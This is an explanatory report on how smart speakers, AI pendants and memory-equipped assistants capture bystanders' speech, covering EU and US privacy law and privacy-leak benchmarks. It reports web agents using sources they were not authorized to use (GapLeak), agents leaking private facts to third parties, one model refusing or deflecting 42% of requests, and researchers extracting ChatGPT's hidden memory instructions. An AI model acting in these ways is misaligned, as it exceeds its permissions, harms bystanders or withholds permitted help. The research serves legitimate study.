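The EDPB gives companies two slightly different instructions for when they discover an accidental recording. In its legal analysis, it tells them to check whether they have a valid basis for each use of the data and to delete the data if they don't. In its recommendations on storage, it tells companies that find such a recording during review to immediately delete it and all associated data, and not to use it for any purpose.

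A drawback of the stricter instruction is that companies could no longer use these recordings to correct their detectors. They could still keep an anonymous count of errors, or ask volunteers to contribute recordings from their homes.

The EDPB says that companies should delete accidental recordings at once, but current practice seems to fall short of this. Meta allows itself 90 days to delete "false wakes" from its glasses. The Alexa histories that Le and colleagues examined contained thousands of recordings that Amazon had already marked as unintended. Either company may handle such recordings differently in the EU.

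### An accidental clip that reveals an illness

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells her visiting sister, "My MS is getting worse." A smart speaker that the woman's partner set up has just activated by mistake, and the server check fails to catch the error. The company stores four seconds of audio and a transcript.

The company has no good lawful basis for keeping this clip. The woman didn't consent, and the contract is with her partner. Article 6 allows a company to rely on a contract only if the person the data is about is a party to it. The company could claim a legitimate interest in checking for the wake word, but that interest ends once the check is over. The EDPB also warns that companies can't use Article 6 to avoid the stricter device rule in the ePrivacy Directive.

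Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data makes the company's position worse, because the clip reveals an illness and none of the exceptions fits. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the ban can apply even if a company was not trying to collect sensitive data, so not knowing what was in the clip may not excuse the company. If a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole batch even if only one item is sensitive.

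The earlier case of *GC and Others* (2019) helps the speaker's maker a little. The Court held that a search engine's responsibility for sensitive data in its results arises when someone asks it to remove a link. But the maker's position is closer to Meta's, because it collects the sound itself through its own product, while a search engine indexes pages that other people have published.

Once a company discovers that it has recorded speech by accident, it has to delete the audio and the transcript. Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase unlawfully processed data "without undue delay", with limited exceptions, such as data it needs for a legal claim. If a contractor has a copy, the company must normally tell the contractor about the deletion.

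The company's obligations are less clear if it has already trained a model on the clip. The EDPB says that when a user withdraws consent, the company must stop using that person's recordings for training but doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained. In this example, however, nobody had ever consented. The company should at least make sure the model can't reproduce the woman's words.

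If the smart speaker had sent the clip to one of the partner's contacts, as the Echo in Portland did, the company might also have to report a personal data breach. The GDPR generally requires a company to notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

These duties apply only once the company discovers an accidental recording. It could find more by having people review more recordings, but then more strangers would hear private speech. A short storage period for every recording avoids this problem, because accidental clips are deleted even if nobody recognizes them as accidental. The EDPB's preferred default goes further, in that an assistant would use people's data only to carry out their requests and would keep neither voice recordings nor a list of past commands.

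### Rights that a guest may never use

If the clip includes her voice, the sister also has the right to ask the company for a copy and to demand that it delete what it holds about her. To do so, she would have to know that the smart speaker had recorded her.

The GDPR has two sets of rules on informing people whose data a company collects. Article 13 applies when the company collects the data directly from the person, and requires it to inform them at that moment. Article 14, which a device maker would much prefer, applies when the data comes from elsewhere. It allows the company up to a month, and excuses it if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

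In December 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 13 applies to body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, because the cameras collect data directly from the passengers. The same reasoning should apply to a microphone on a shelf or in a pendant. Under Article 13, the only general excuse for not informing people is that they already have the information.

The EDPB similarly says in its guidelines that companies should inform accidental users by the time the processing takes place, but it concedes that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice". It also recommends that a device signal its status with both light and sound. A guest facing away from the speaker would notice a short tone if they were paying attention.

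Even if the sister finds out, the company may not be able to tell which recordings include her. Under Article 11, it does not have to collect more data just to identify her, and if it can't identify her, she loses most of her rights unless she gives it more information. She could provide her sister's address and the time of her visit. She could also offer a voice sample, but that would give the company more data about her.

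The GDPR is also weak on compensation. People can claim for distress as well as financial loss, but the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that they must show they suffered some damage, and a guest who never learns of a recording has no distress to show. In California, a person can claim $5,000 for an illegal recording without proving any loss.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, someone who kept friends' birthdays on a phone would have to tell each friend what the data was for.

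The leading case on its limits concerned František Ryneš, a Czech man whose family had been attacked several times and whose windows had been broken repeatedly. In October 2007 he fixed a camera under the eaves of his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. Within two days, somebody broke another window with a catapult. The footage helped to identify two suspects, one of whom asked the Czech regulator whether the camera was legal. The regulator found that Ryneš had violated data protection law by filming people without informing them or getting their consent.

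The Court of Justice ruled on December 11, 2014, that the household exemption did not cover the camera, in a judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*. The Court interpreted the exemption narrowly, stressing the word "purely". Because the camera covered a public space, even partially, it was "directed outwards from the private setting" of the person using it. The case arose under an earlier directive, but the GDPR uses the same wording.

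The camera could still have been legal without the exemption. *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014) explains that the law still takes into account a person's legitimate interest in protecting their family and property. Ryneš could therefore have argued that filming the footpath was justified even without everyone's consent.

Woods (2014), a law professor at the University of Essex, wrote in an analysis published the day after the judgment that the ruling could apply not only to fixed cameras but also to other recording devices that individuals use in public. Pendants and smart glasses are now obvious examples of such devices.

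### Is a pendant wearer exempt?

The household exemption can cover only the wearer. The GDPR's explanatory note, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* (gdpr-info.eu), says that the regulation applies to companies that "provide the means" for household processing. A pendant's maker therefore has to follow the GDPR even when its customer is exempt.

There is a good case for exempting the wearer. Recording conversations to remember them is similar to keeping a diary. In *Ryneš*, the Court said that letters and address books remain purely personal even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. Sending the sound to a company's servers need not change this, because people also keep private emails and photos on company servers. Recital 18 lists online activity as a possible example of household use. If wearers were controllers, they would have to give their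 friends privacy notices and answer requests for copies of conversations.

The opposing argument starts from the Court's narrow reading of the exemption. Unlike a diary, which mentions other people incidentally, a pendant records everything they say within range. On a train, it reaches beyond the wearer's private life at least as much as Ryneš's camera did.

The wearer also chooses to send other people's speech to a business that may use it for its own purposes. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that an online shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its site was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. A bystander could argue that a wearer does much the same by bringing the microphone into the room. But the shop was a business that benefited commercially from the button, so the comparison is weaker for someone who only wants to remember a conversation.

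No EU court appears to have ruled on a pendant. From the existing cases, the setting and purpose of the recording should matter more than where the company stores it:

| Where the wearer records | Does the GDPR apply to the wearer? | Does it apply to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends at home | Probably not | Yes |
| A train or café | Probably, after *Ryneš* | Yes |
| A work meeting | Yes, because it is professional | Yes |

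A person who records a dinner with friends on a wearable device may be exempt from data protection law because the recording is personal. If the company behind the device only stores recordings on the wearer's behalf, it can claim to be a processor. Most duties to inform people and justify the recording belong to the controller, which in this case would be the exempt wearer. The friends might then have nobody to hold responsible for failing to tell them about the recording.

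A company that processes recordings for a client takes on a controller's duties if it also uses them for its own purposes. In the European Data Protection Board's example of a bank's voice app, the assistant's maker becomes a controller when it uses the bank's data to improve its own speech recognition. American courts apply a similar idea when they treat a notetaker company as a third party because it trains its AI on customers' meetings.

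### Enforcement in Hamburg, Paris and Washington

European regulators have rarely taken formal action against voice assistants. On August 1, 2019, three weeks after VRT reported on Google's reviewers, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a proceeding to stop Google from having people listen to Assistant recordings. The Irish regulator normally supervises Google because the company's main European office is in Ireland, but Hamburg used an emergency power that lets another regulator act within its own territory for up to three months.

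Google had already paused the reviews and promised to keep them paused across the EU for at least three months. The proceeding helped change Google's behavior quickly, but Hamburg doesn't appear to have issued a formal ban or fine, so there was no ruling on whether the reviews had been lawful.

The French case is a criminal investigation. In February 2025, the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint about Siri based on the testimony of Thomas Le Bonniec, who had analyzed recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland in 2019. The complaint also prompted a French class action, according to *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* reported on October 6, 2025, that the Paris prosecutor had referred the investigation to France's cybercrime office.

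SC Media reports that Le Bonniec wants investigators to find out how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it keeps them. Apple says it "has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles" and has never sold the data. This denial doesn't address Le Bonniec's main complaint, that contractors listened to intimate recordings. As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges or closed the case.

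The clearest enforcement result comes from the United States, which has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. They alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and kept some transcripts even after parents asked it to delete their child's data.

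Amazon said it needed the recordings partly to improve Alexa. The FTC argued that this did not justify keeping them forever, a position that is essentially the GDPR's storage limitation principle. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, and a federal court approved the settlement that July. The order requires Amazon to delete inactive child profiles and prohibits it from training its algorithms on data that parents have asked it to delete.

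The FTC has since made this requirement more explicit. Its amended COPPA rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, bans indefinite storage of children's data and requires a written retention policy. It also allows a company to collect a child's voice without a parent's prior consent if it uses the audio only to respond to a request and deletes it immediately afterward.

### Voiceprints

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software can use to recognize a person's voice. Article 9 of the GDPR gives voiceprints extra protection when a company uses them to identify someone. This affects bystanders because an assistant that looks for its owner's voice may have to analyze every other voice in the room. The EDPB recommends that assistants create and match voiceprints only on the device, and only when a user starts the process, for example by saying "identification".

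In the United States, the strongest law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting someone's voiceprint. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated collection of the same person's voiceprint by the same method has counted as a single violation.

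The Illinois law protects a guest better than a one-party wiretap law does, because the device's owner can't sign the release for anyone else. Texas also requires notice and consent for voiceprints, but only the state's attorney general can sue. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one that it had collected voiceprints through products such as Google Assistant. Google did not admit wrongdoing.

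Biometric laws protect the measurements of a voice rather than the words. A recording of someone describing an illness yields a voiceprint only if software extracts an identifying pattern from it, and Washington State's biometric law explicitly excludes audio recordings.

The voice profile behind a label such as "Speaker 1" may not reveal who the person is. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a man who didn't use Facebook but appeared in other people's photos, because the face measurements Meta had created could not identify him. The maker of a listening pendant could use the same argument against a bystander's claim, but it would be less convincing once the wearer replaced "Speaker 1" with a name.

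Some states have begun to limit the collection of personal data more generally. Since October 2025, Maryland has required many companies to collect only the personal data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested, though a guest who is recorded has usually not requested one.

### New guidance and the Digital Omnibus

The EDPB wrote its 2021 guidelines for assistants that answer short commands. No EU-wide guidance on AI pendants or glasses appears to have replaced them. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly so as to allow open-ended tasks. It also warned that agents might process more personal information than their instructions require. An assistant that listens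 all day in case something is useful carries both risks.

American officials have started to look at wearable devices under recording laws rather than data protection law. Qureshi (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Are Looking into Apple Watch's New Always-Listening AI Features* that state prosecutors are reviewing two Apple Watch features, Live Rewind and Siri Recap.

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital laws. It would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy cookie rules, among other laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*).

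One of the Commission's proposals could have weakened protection for bystanders by making clear that information is not personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The maker of a smart speaker might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover an unknown guest's voice. The member states want to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states would add wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

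The member states also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which Rudl (2026) criticizes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as a loss of privacy. The Commission's original draft included a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training material despite a company's efforts to keep it out. The company would have to remove any such data it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would instead have to stop the AI from revealing the data.

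The draft exception could affect the woman in Lyon if her clip had entered a training set before anyone noticed the mistake. Her remark about MS would no longer automatically make the training unlawful under Article 9, although the company would still need a lawful basis under Article 6. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text. On November 17, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned, so for now the company would have to follow the existing rules.

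## What assistants with memory keep and reveal

If the smart speaker in Lyon also sent recordings to an AI assistant with memory, the woman's remark about her MS could outlast the four-second clip. The assistant might store it as a fact about the household and use it months later, when her partner asks for help with an email or a purchase.

### From a remark to a memory

Software typically builds a memory in stages. First, a language model summarizes the transcript of a conversation and picks out facts that seem worth keeping. Another model converts each fact into a list of numbers, so that facts with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists form a search index. When the user makes a request, the software converts it into a list in the same way, finds the stored facts with the closest lists, and passes those facts to the assistant.

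| Form | What the company might hold |
|---|---|
| Clip | Four seconds of sound |
| Transcript | "My MS is getting worse." |
| Summary | "The family talked about a visit and a health problem." |
| Extracted fact | "The user has multiple sclerosis." |
| Index entry | Numbers that match the fact to requests about doctors or insurance |

The extracted fact is wrong, because the user of this account is the woman's partner. A memory system can easily make this mistake if it doesn't record who was speaking. *HoMe* (2026), which describes how developers tuned such a system, reports failures in which the software found the right note, but the note didn't record who had said what, so no later search could recover it. If the partner asked the assistant to fill in a travel insurance form, it might declare an illness the partner doesn't have.

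Developers may also want the software to keep a lot. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants turn conversations into memories, includes a prompt instructing the model to aim for "high recall" and to preserve specific dates, names and preferences. Keeping these details makes an assistant more useful but works against data minimisation.

An assistant with memory can turn a passing remark into a lasting description of a person. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with chats in which a user discussed something mundane, such as organizing a garage, and made a passing remark that touched on anxiety, numbers or forms. Five models then wrote notes for future use. Between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned the subject of the remark, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made it. The effect on later answers was weaker. DeepSeek was the only model that the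 remark clearly caused to leave out more of the information the user needed, by 8 percentage points.

Software turns a recording into transcripts, summaries and habit records. Deleting the recording doesn't delete these unless the company has kept track of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run continuously, notes that tests of wearable devices rarely check whether a deletion reaches these derived records. Nobody has shown how a deletion request would remove a year's worth of them.

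### What current assistants keep and show

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, reproduced the template that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory in September 2025. They obtained it with a technique for extracting an assistant's hidden instructions. The template places the stored memories, as ordinary text, before the user's request. It describes them as "Inferred from past conversations with the user" and includes an instruction to consider them when answering. A model that works this way receives facts unrelated to the request and has to determine which ones to leave out.

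Companies don't publish the full details of how their assistants' memories work, so researchers have to test them from outside. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two users, each with about 83 personal attributes such as an employer, an illness or a debt. The users mentioned these while chatting about ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

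The researchers then deleted the chats but left the assistants' long-term memory on. They looked at the page where users can view their memories, asked "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each attribute by name. The table shows the percentage of attributes that each method found:

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
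| ChatGPT | 40 | 31 | 71 | 81 |
| Replika | 39 | 42 | 48 | 59 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18 | 35 | 40 |
| Gemini | 0 | 17 | 30 | 34 |
| Claude | 25 | 6 | 25 | 31 |

About half of what ChatGPT had kept did not appear on its memory page, where a user would look for it. ChatGPT may have correctly guessed a few of the hidden attributes, such as gender, but the researchers gave the two people unusual details to make guessing difficult.

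Jarin and colleagues next deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still revealed the correct attribute in 17.8% of its answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. Companies acknowledge that deletion can take time, so these rates might have been lower after a longer wait. ChatGPT's answers included a history of ulcerative colitis, which is hard to guess.

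Copilot and Claude also kept more attributes when users asked for help with a pasted email or document that contained words like "remember." Copilot's share rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude's from 31% to 47%. People often say "remember" to each other, as in "Remember, Dad's scan is on Tuesday." An assistant that picks up this sentence through a microphone might respond to the same cue, although the researchers tested only typed text.

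### A testable form of data minimisation

The legal duty to keep only what a purpose requires is hard to test while "requires" remains vague. One way to make it precise is to ask how much data an assistant could lose before it did a task noticeably worse. Let *D* be all the data it has, *t* the task, and *u* a score for how well it does the task. The minimal data is then the smallest subset *S* of *D* for which:

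*u*(*S*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*D*, *t*) − *ε*

The tolerance, *ε*, is the loss of quality that people are willing to accept.

Suppose Tom wears a recording pendant to dinner with his wife, Leila, and their friend Marcus. Afterward, he asks his assistant to put Leila's birthday dinner in his calendar. A perfect entry scores 100 points:

| What the pendant heard | Points toward the calendar entry |
|---|---|
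| The birthday dinner is on Friday the 18th | 50 |
| It starts at 7 p.m. | 25 |
| It is at Rosa's on Mill Street | 15 |
| Marcus is coming | 10 |
| Marcus can't drink because of his new medication | 0 |
| Leila's sister is behind on her rent | 0 |

If Tom accepts no loss, the assistant needs the first four facts. If he accepts a loss of 10 points, it can do without the guest list, and if he accepts 25, it needs only the date and time. It doesn't need the medication or the rent in any of these cases. But if Tom asks it to choose a different restaurant that everyone will enjoy, it needs to know that Marcus can't drink. Whether a fact is necessary therefore depends on the task, much as, under contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its setting.

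The definition counts every fact equally, so a start time and a diagnosis are the same amount of data. Giving sensitive facts more weight and minimizing the total weight would fix this. The choice of units matters too. If Leila said, "Let's eat at seven, after Marcus's scan," an assistant that keeps whole sentences can't keep the time without the scan, but one that extracts facts can.

Checking every subset is impossible with many facts, as the invented people in *CIMemories* have about 147 attributes each, which gives roughly 10⁴⁴ subsets. A tester can instead remove one fact at a time and leave it out if the score stays within the tolerance. The final set may not be the smallest possible, but no remaining fact can be removed without exceeding the tolerance.

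Mireshghallah and colleagues use a simpler approximation, labeling each attribute as necessary or inappropriate to share for each task and leaving out unclear cases. On average, about seven attributes were necessary for a task and about 84 were inappropriate.

### Storing, using and disclosing

An assistant can apply this test when it stores a fact, when it uses the fact, and when it shares it with someone else. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) also treats these as separate decisions, and an assistant can get one right and another wrong.

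To choose Tom's restaurant, the assistant has to store the fact that Marcus doesn't drink, but not the reason. It should use that fact to find a place with good alcohol-free drinks, but it doesn't need to tell the restaurant about Marcus when it books the table. If it also stores the medication, it has kept more than it needs, even if it never discloses it. Marcus may still object, because a hacker, a court or a later version of the assistant could access what was stored.

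### The argument that assistants cannot minimise

Suppose that three months later, Tom asks for a gift idea for Marcus. An assistant that had kept the remark about medication would know not to suggest whisky, but nobody at the dinner could have predicted this use. Examples like this support an argument that a general assistant can't minimise data at all:

1. An assistant can keep only what it needs if somebody fixes its purpose in advance.
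2. The value of a general assistant lies in uses that nobody foresaw.
3. Any limit on what it keeps will rule out some of those uses.
4. Therefore, any limit defeats the point of having the assistant.

There is evidence for parts of this. *HoMe* found that details a memory system leaves out when it writes a note cannot be recovered later. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark in which assistants did better searching detailed records than relying on condensed ones.

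It is also hard to predict which facts will turn out to be sensitive. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory showing that the code belongs to a counseling program at a particular clinic. Each item is harmless when the assistant stores it, but together they reveal that the user has counseling there on that date.

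The first premise doesn't cover cases where the purpose is fixed when the user makes a request. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a system that checks each stored memory against the current request, so it can allow a memory for one question and exclude it for another. The system removes excluded memories from the text the model reads, so the model can't include them in its answer by accident.

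This supports limiting how data is used, but not how much is stored. Marcus's medication would still be in the archive, where an agent might use it without authorization. *GapLeak* (2026) found that when web agents lacked information they needed for a task, they turned to sources they were not authorized to use. Restricting what an agent was supposed to use did not remove the risk while it could still access the data. European law also requires a company to specify its purpose when it collects data, so it may be too late to choose one afterward.

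More of an assistant's value is foreseeable than the second premise implies. Amazon advertises Bee partly as a way to keep track of commitments, a purpose it can state in advance. *Jarvis* (2026) presents a voice assistant that saves a personal fact only if it is confident enough that the speaker is stating something lasting about themselves or asking it to remember. It would keep "I usually spend forty dollars" but not "Only sixty tonight", and it is meant to ignore speech addressed to someone else. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) proposes an always-listening assistant that captures only its owner's voice. Neither design would have kept what Marcus said about his medication, but the assistant could ask Tom whether Marcus drinks.

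The step from the third premise to the conclusion is the weakest. Losing some uses doesn't make an assistant pointless, any more than forgetting makes a person useless as a friend, so the formal definition includes a tolerance.

Extra memories can also make an assistant worse. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 a fixed number of facts necessary for a task and gradually added facts that were inappropriate for it. As the inappropriate facts accumulated, GPT-5 revealed more of them but shared no more of the necessary ones.

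The argument is also based only on value to the user. Tom gets a slightly better gift idea from the remark about medication, while Marcus bears the risk of having that remark in a searchable archive.

An assistant doesn't have to keep everything just because it can't know in advance exactly which facts it will need. Anyone who takes notes faces the same uncertainty. A company that can't name any purpose for the data beyond possible future usefulness has a reason to collect less, especially from people who never asked for its product.

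### What agents disclose when they act

Most experiments give an assistant both relevant and irrelevant private facts and count how often it reveals the irrelevant ones. *PrivacyLens* (2024) was an early example that tested models' actions instead of their opinions about privacy. A GPT-4 agent carried out the earlier steps of each task and various models then wrote the final message or took the final action, so the test couldn't show how each model would have behaved on its own. *PrivacyLens* found that neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem.

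*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) had agents complete 246 whole tasks on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the software platform GitLab. Each task came with an invented chat, email or note. In one, a couple discusses furnishing their first apartment, buying a television and picking up prescriptions. The agent has to find the television and add it to a wish list without revealing the medical details.

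GPT-4o mini leaked irrelevant private information in 46% of tasks, GPT-4o in 36%, GPT-4 Turbo in 25%, two Llama models in 12% each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. The agents completed only a third to a half of the tasks, and some might have leaked more if they had got further. They leaked most when they had to write at length. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but only one of the 26 wish-list tasks.

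The researchers also asked most of the models directly whether sharing each detail was acceptable. They concluded that such questions often make models look more careful than they are. But in this comparison, they list the models' task-completion scores as the scores for actual behavior, apparently by mistake. By the correct scores, GPT-4o protected privacy 92% of the time when asked and 64% when acting, and GPT-4o mini had a similar gap. GPT-4 Turbo's two scores were nearly equal, and both Llama models protected privacy better in practice than their answers suggested.

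*CIMemories* is closer to an assistant with long-term memory. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models the full set of memories for each of ten invented people and asked them to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, doctor or employer. One message about a lease told the landlord that a state board had suspended the writer's nursing license. The researchers counted an attribute as violated if a model ever revealed it where it didn't belong, across all the tasks and five attempts at each:

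| Model | Inappropriate attributes revealed at least once | Necessary attributes shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

This measure is deliberately strict. The average attribute was inappropriate for about 26 tasks, so each model had about 130 chances to reveal it. A model with a 1% chance of revealing it each time would have a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of doing so at least once. GPT-5's score of 25% is therefore compatible with very few leaks per message. However, someone who uses an assistant every day also gives it hundreds of chances to reveal private information.

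*CIMemories* may also be hard to reproduce. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the published data lacks labels and that many of the memories make sense only when read together.

### The newest agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents that can read a user's calendar, messages and documents. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents in 117 scenarios, such as messaging a colleague the office supplies listed on a shopping list that also contained personal items. On average, the agents leaked in 68% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 97% of scenarios but leaked in 98%. Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81% and leaked in 14%. GPT-5.4 leaked in 19%, partly because it refused or deflected 42% of requests.

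Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested even newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check in its message to the hiring manager. The table shows some of the 12 combinations of model and agent software:

| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | With a leak in any of five runs |
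|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 88% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94% | 98% |

All 12 combinations completed at least 93% of the tasks, so their leaks weren't a sign of general incompetence. The agents protected obvious secrets better than ordinary personal details, leaking on average 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences. This is worrying for household conversation because much of what people say in confidence, such as an opinion of the neighbors' kitchen, doesn't look like a secret.

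Neither benchmark measures how often agents leak in daily life, because Goel and Gurevych used a search that favored scenarios likely to cause leaks, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. The results are more useful for comparing agents.

An agent can also disclose memories by email. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini personal details in text containing words such as "remember", then had it send emails. The emails revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a miscarriage and a home address, although nobody had mentioned these in the current conversation. The researchers designed their prompts to draw the information out, so the experiment shows only that such leaks are possible. The other four assistants didn't send emails on their own during the tests.

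### Are newer models more careful?

Newer models can complete far more complex tasks than the models *PrivacyLens* tested, but they aren't consistently better at withholding private facts. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 revealed more details that it should have withheld than the older GPT-4o did, though it also shared more of the necessary ones. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026, leaked more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February. The comparison isn't perfect, because Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line.

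GPT-6 Astra leaked on fewer than half of the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. Some of this apparent improvement may be due to chance. Agents behave differently from run to run, so if the researchers had run GPT-5.6 Sol again on the same tasks, it would probably also have leaked on fewer of them.

How much a model leaks seems to depend more on which company made it than on when it was released. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out within about two months of each other, but one leaked on a third of the tasks and the other on nearly all. Differences in training may explain some of this. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training to make a model more helpful can make it more likely to bring up private memories where they don't belong. No benchmark described here has tested models from both 2024 and late 2026 on the same tasks, so the overall trend is uncertain.

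### Memory systems and overheard speech

Few experiments follow a fact from conversation to storage to disclosure. Yang and colleagues did this with 288 invented cases like the counseling appointment, in which the sensitive connection appears only when an assistant combines information from several sessions. They ran six memory systems, each supplying stored notes to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model then wrote an ordinary message that didn't require the sensitive information.

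The model revealed the full connection in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 23% when it could read all the original conversations. Selective memory therefore reduced disclosure. But the model wrote satisfactory messages in at most about a fifth of cases, so a more capable assistant might behave differently.

LangMem had the fewest disclosures, but it stored all the key details in only 60% of the trials, while several other systems stored them in nearly all. When the details did reach the model, it disclosed the connection about as often with LangMem as with the other systems. LangMem apparently had fewer disclosures because it stored less.

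All of these tests use text, and in most of them the private facts come from the user. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests overheard speech directly. Each of its 200 test recordings has a main speaker and a bystander in the background. In half of them, pairs of volunteers read scripts for settings such as a coffee shop or a shared living room. The researchers made the other half by mixing quieter speech into recordings of meetings.

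Researchers described the main speaker to each model and told it to ignore everyone else. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the main speaker and a bystander. The correct response to any question about the bystander was "I don't know". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that response to 59% of the bystander questions, GPT-4o's audio version to 45%, and Kimi-Audio to 31%. Llama-Omni 2 reached 87%, but only because it gave that response to almost every question, including those about the main speaker, of which it answered 33% correctly.

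Some of the models' answers were wrong, so answering didn't always reveal anything. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because a pendant wouldn't normally have a description of what its wearer was about to say. Without the description, Gemini's score fell to 46%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment tested only whether they would reveal the bystander's words, not whether they would store them. The table shows which abilities each experiment tested. It includes *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether assistants set aside a stored preference when it would be inappropriate, such as a taste for jokes when writing to a tax office.

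| Experiment | Not storing | Not using | Not disclosing | Overheard speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyLens* | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Goel and Gurevych | No | No | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yoon and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Remembered as Brief* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
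| Jarin and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these experiments tested what an assistant with memory stores after hearing a bystander's speech. For Marcus or the woman in Lyon, that is the most important test, because neither can see the assistant's memory or ask it to forget.

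## Ways to make an assistant keep less

Marcus can't ask Tom's assistant to delete what he said about his medication, but its designers can make it less likely to record or keep the remark. They can set limits before capture, during processing, at storage, and when the assistant retrieves stored information. They can also train the model to withhold private facts. Earlier limits protect Marcus with less reliance on software he can't see.

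### Before capture

The microphone button on an Amazon Echo electronically disconnects the microphones and turns on a red light. The wake-word detector then receives no sound, so the device can't activate by accident. Muting only in software is weaker because a bug could undo it. Guests can also press the button and see the light, which makes it one of the few controls that don't depend on the owner's account.

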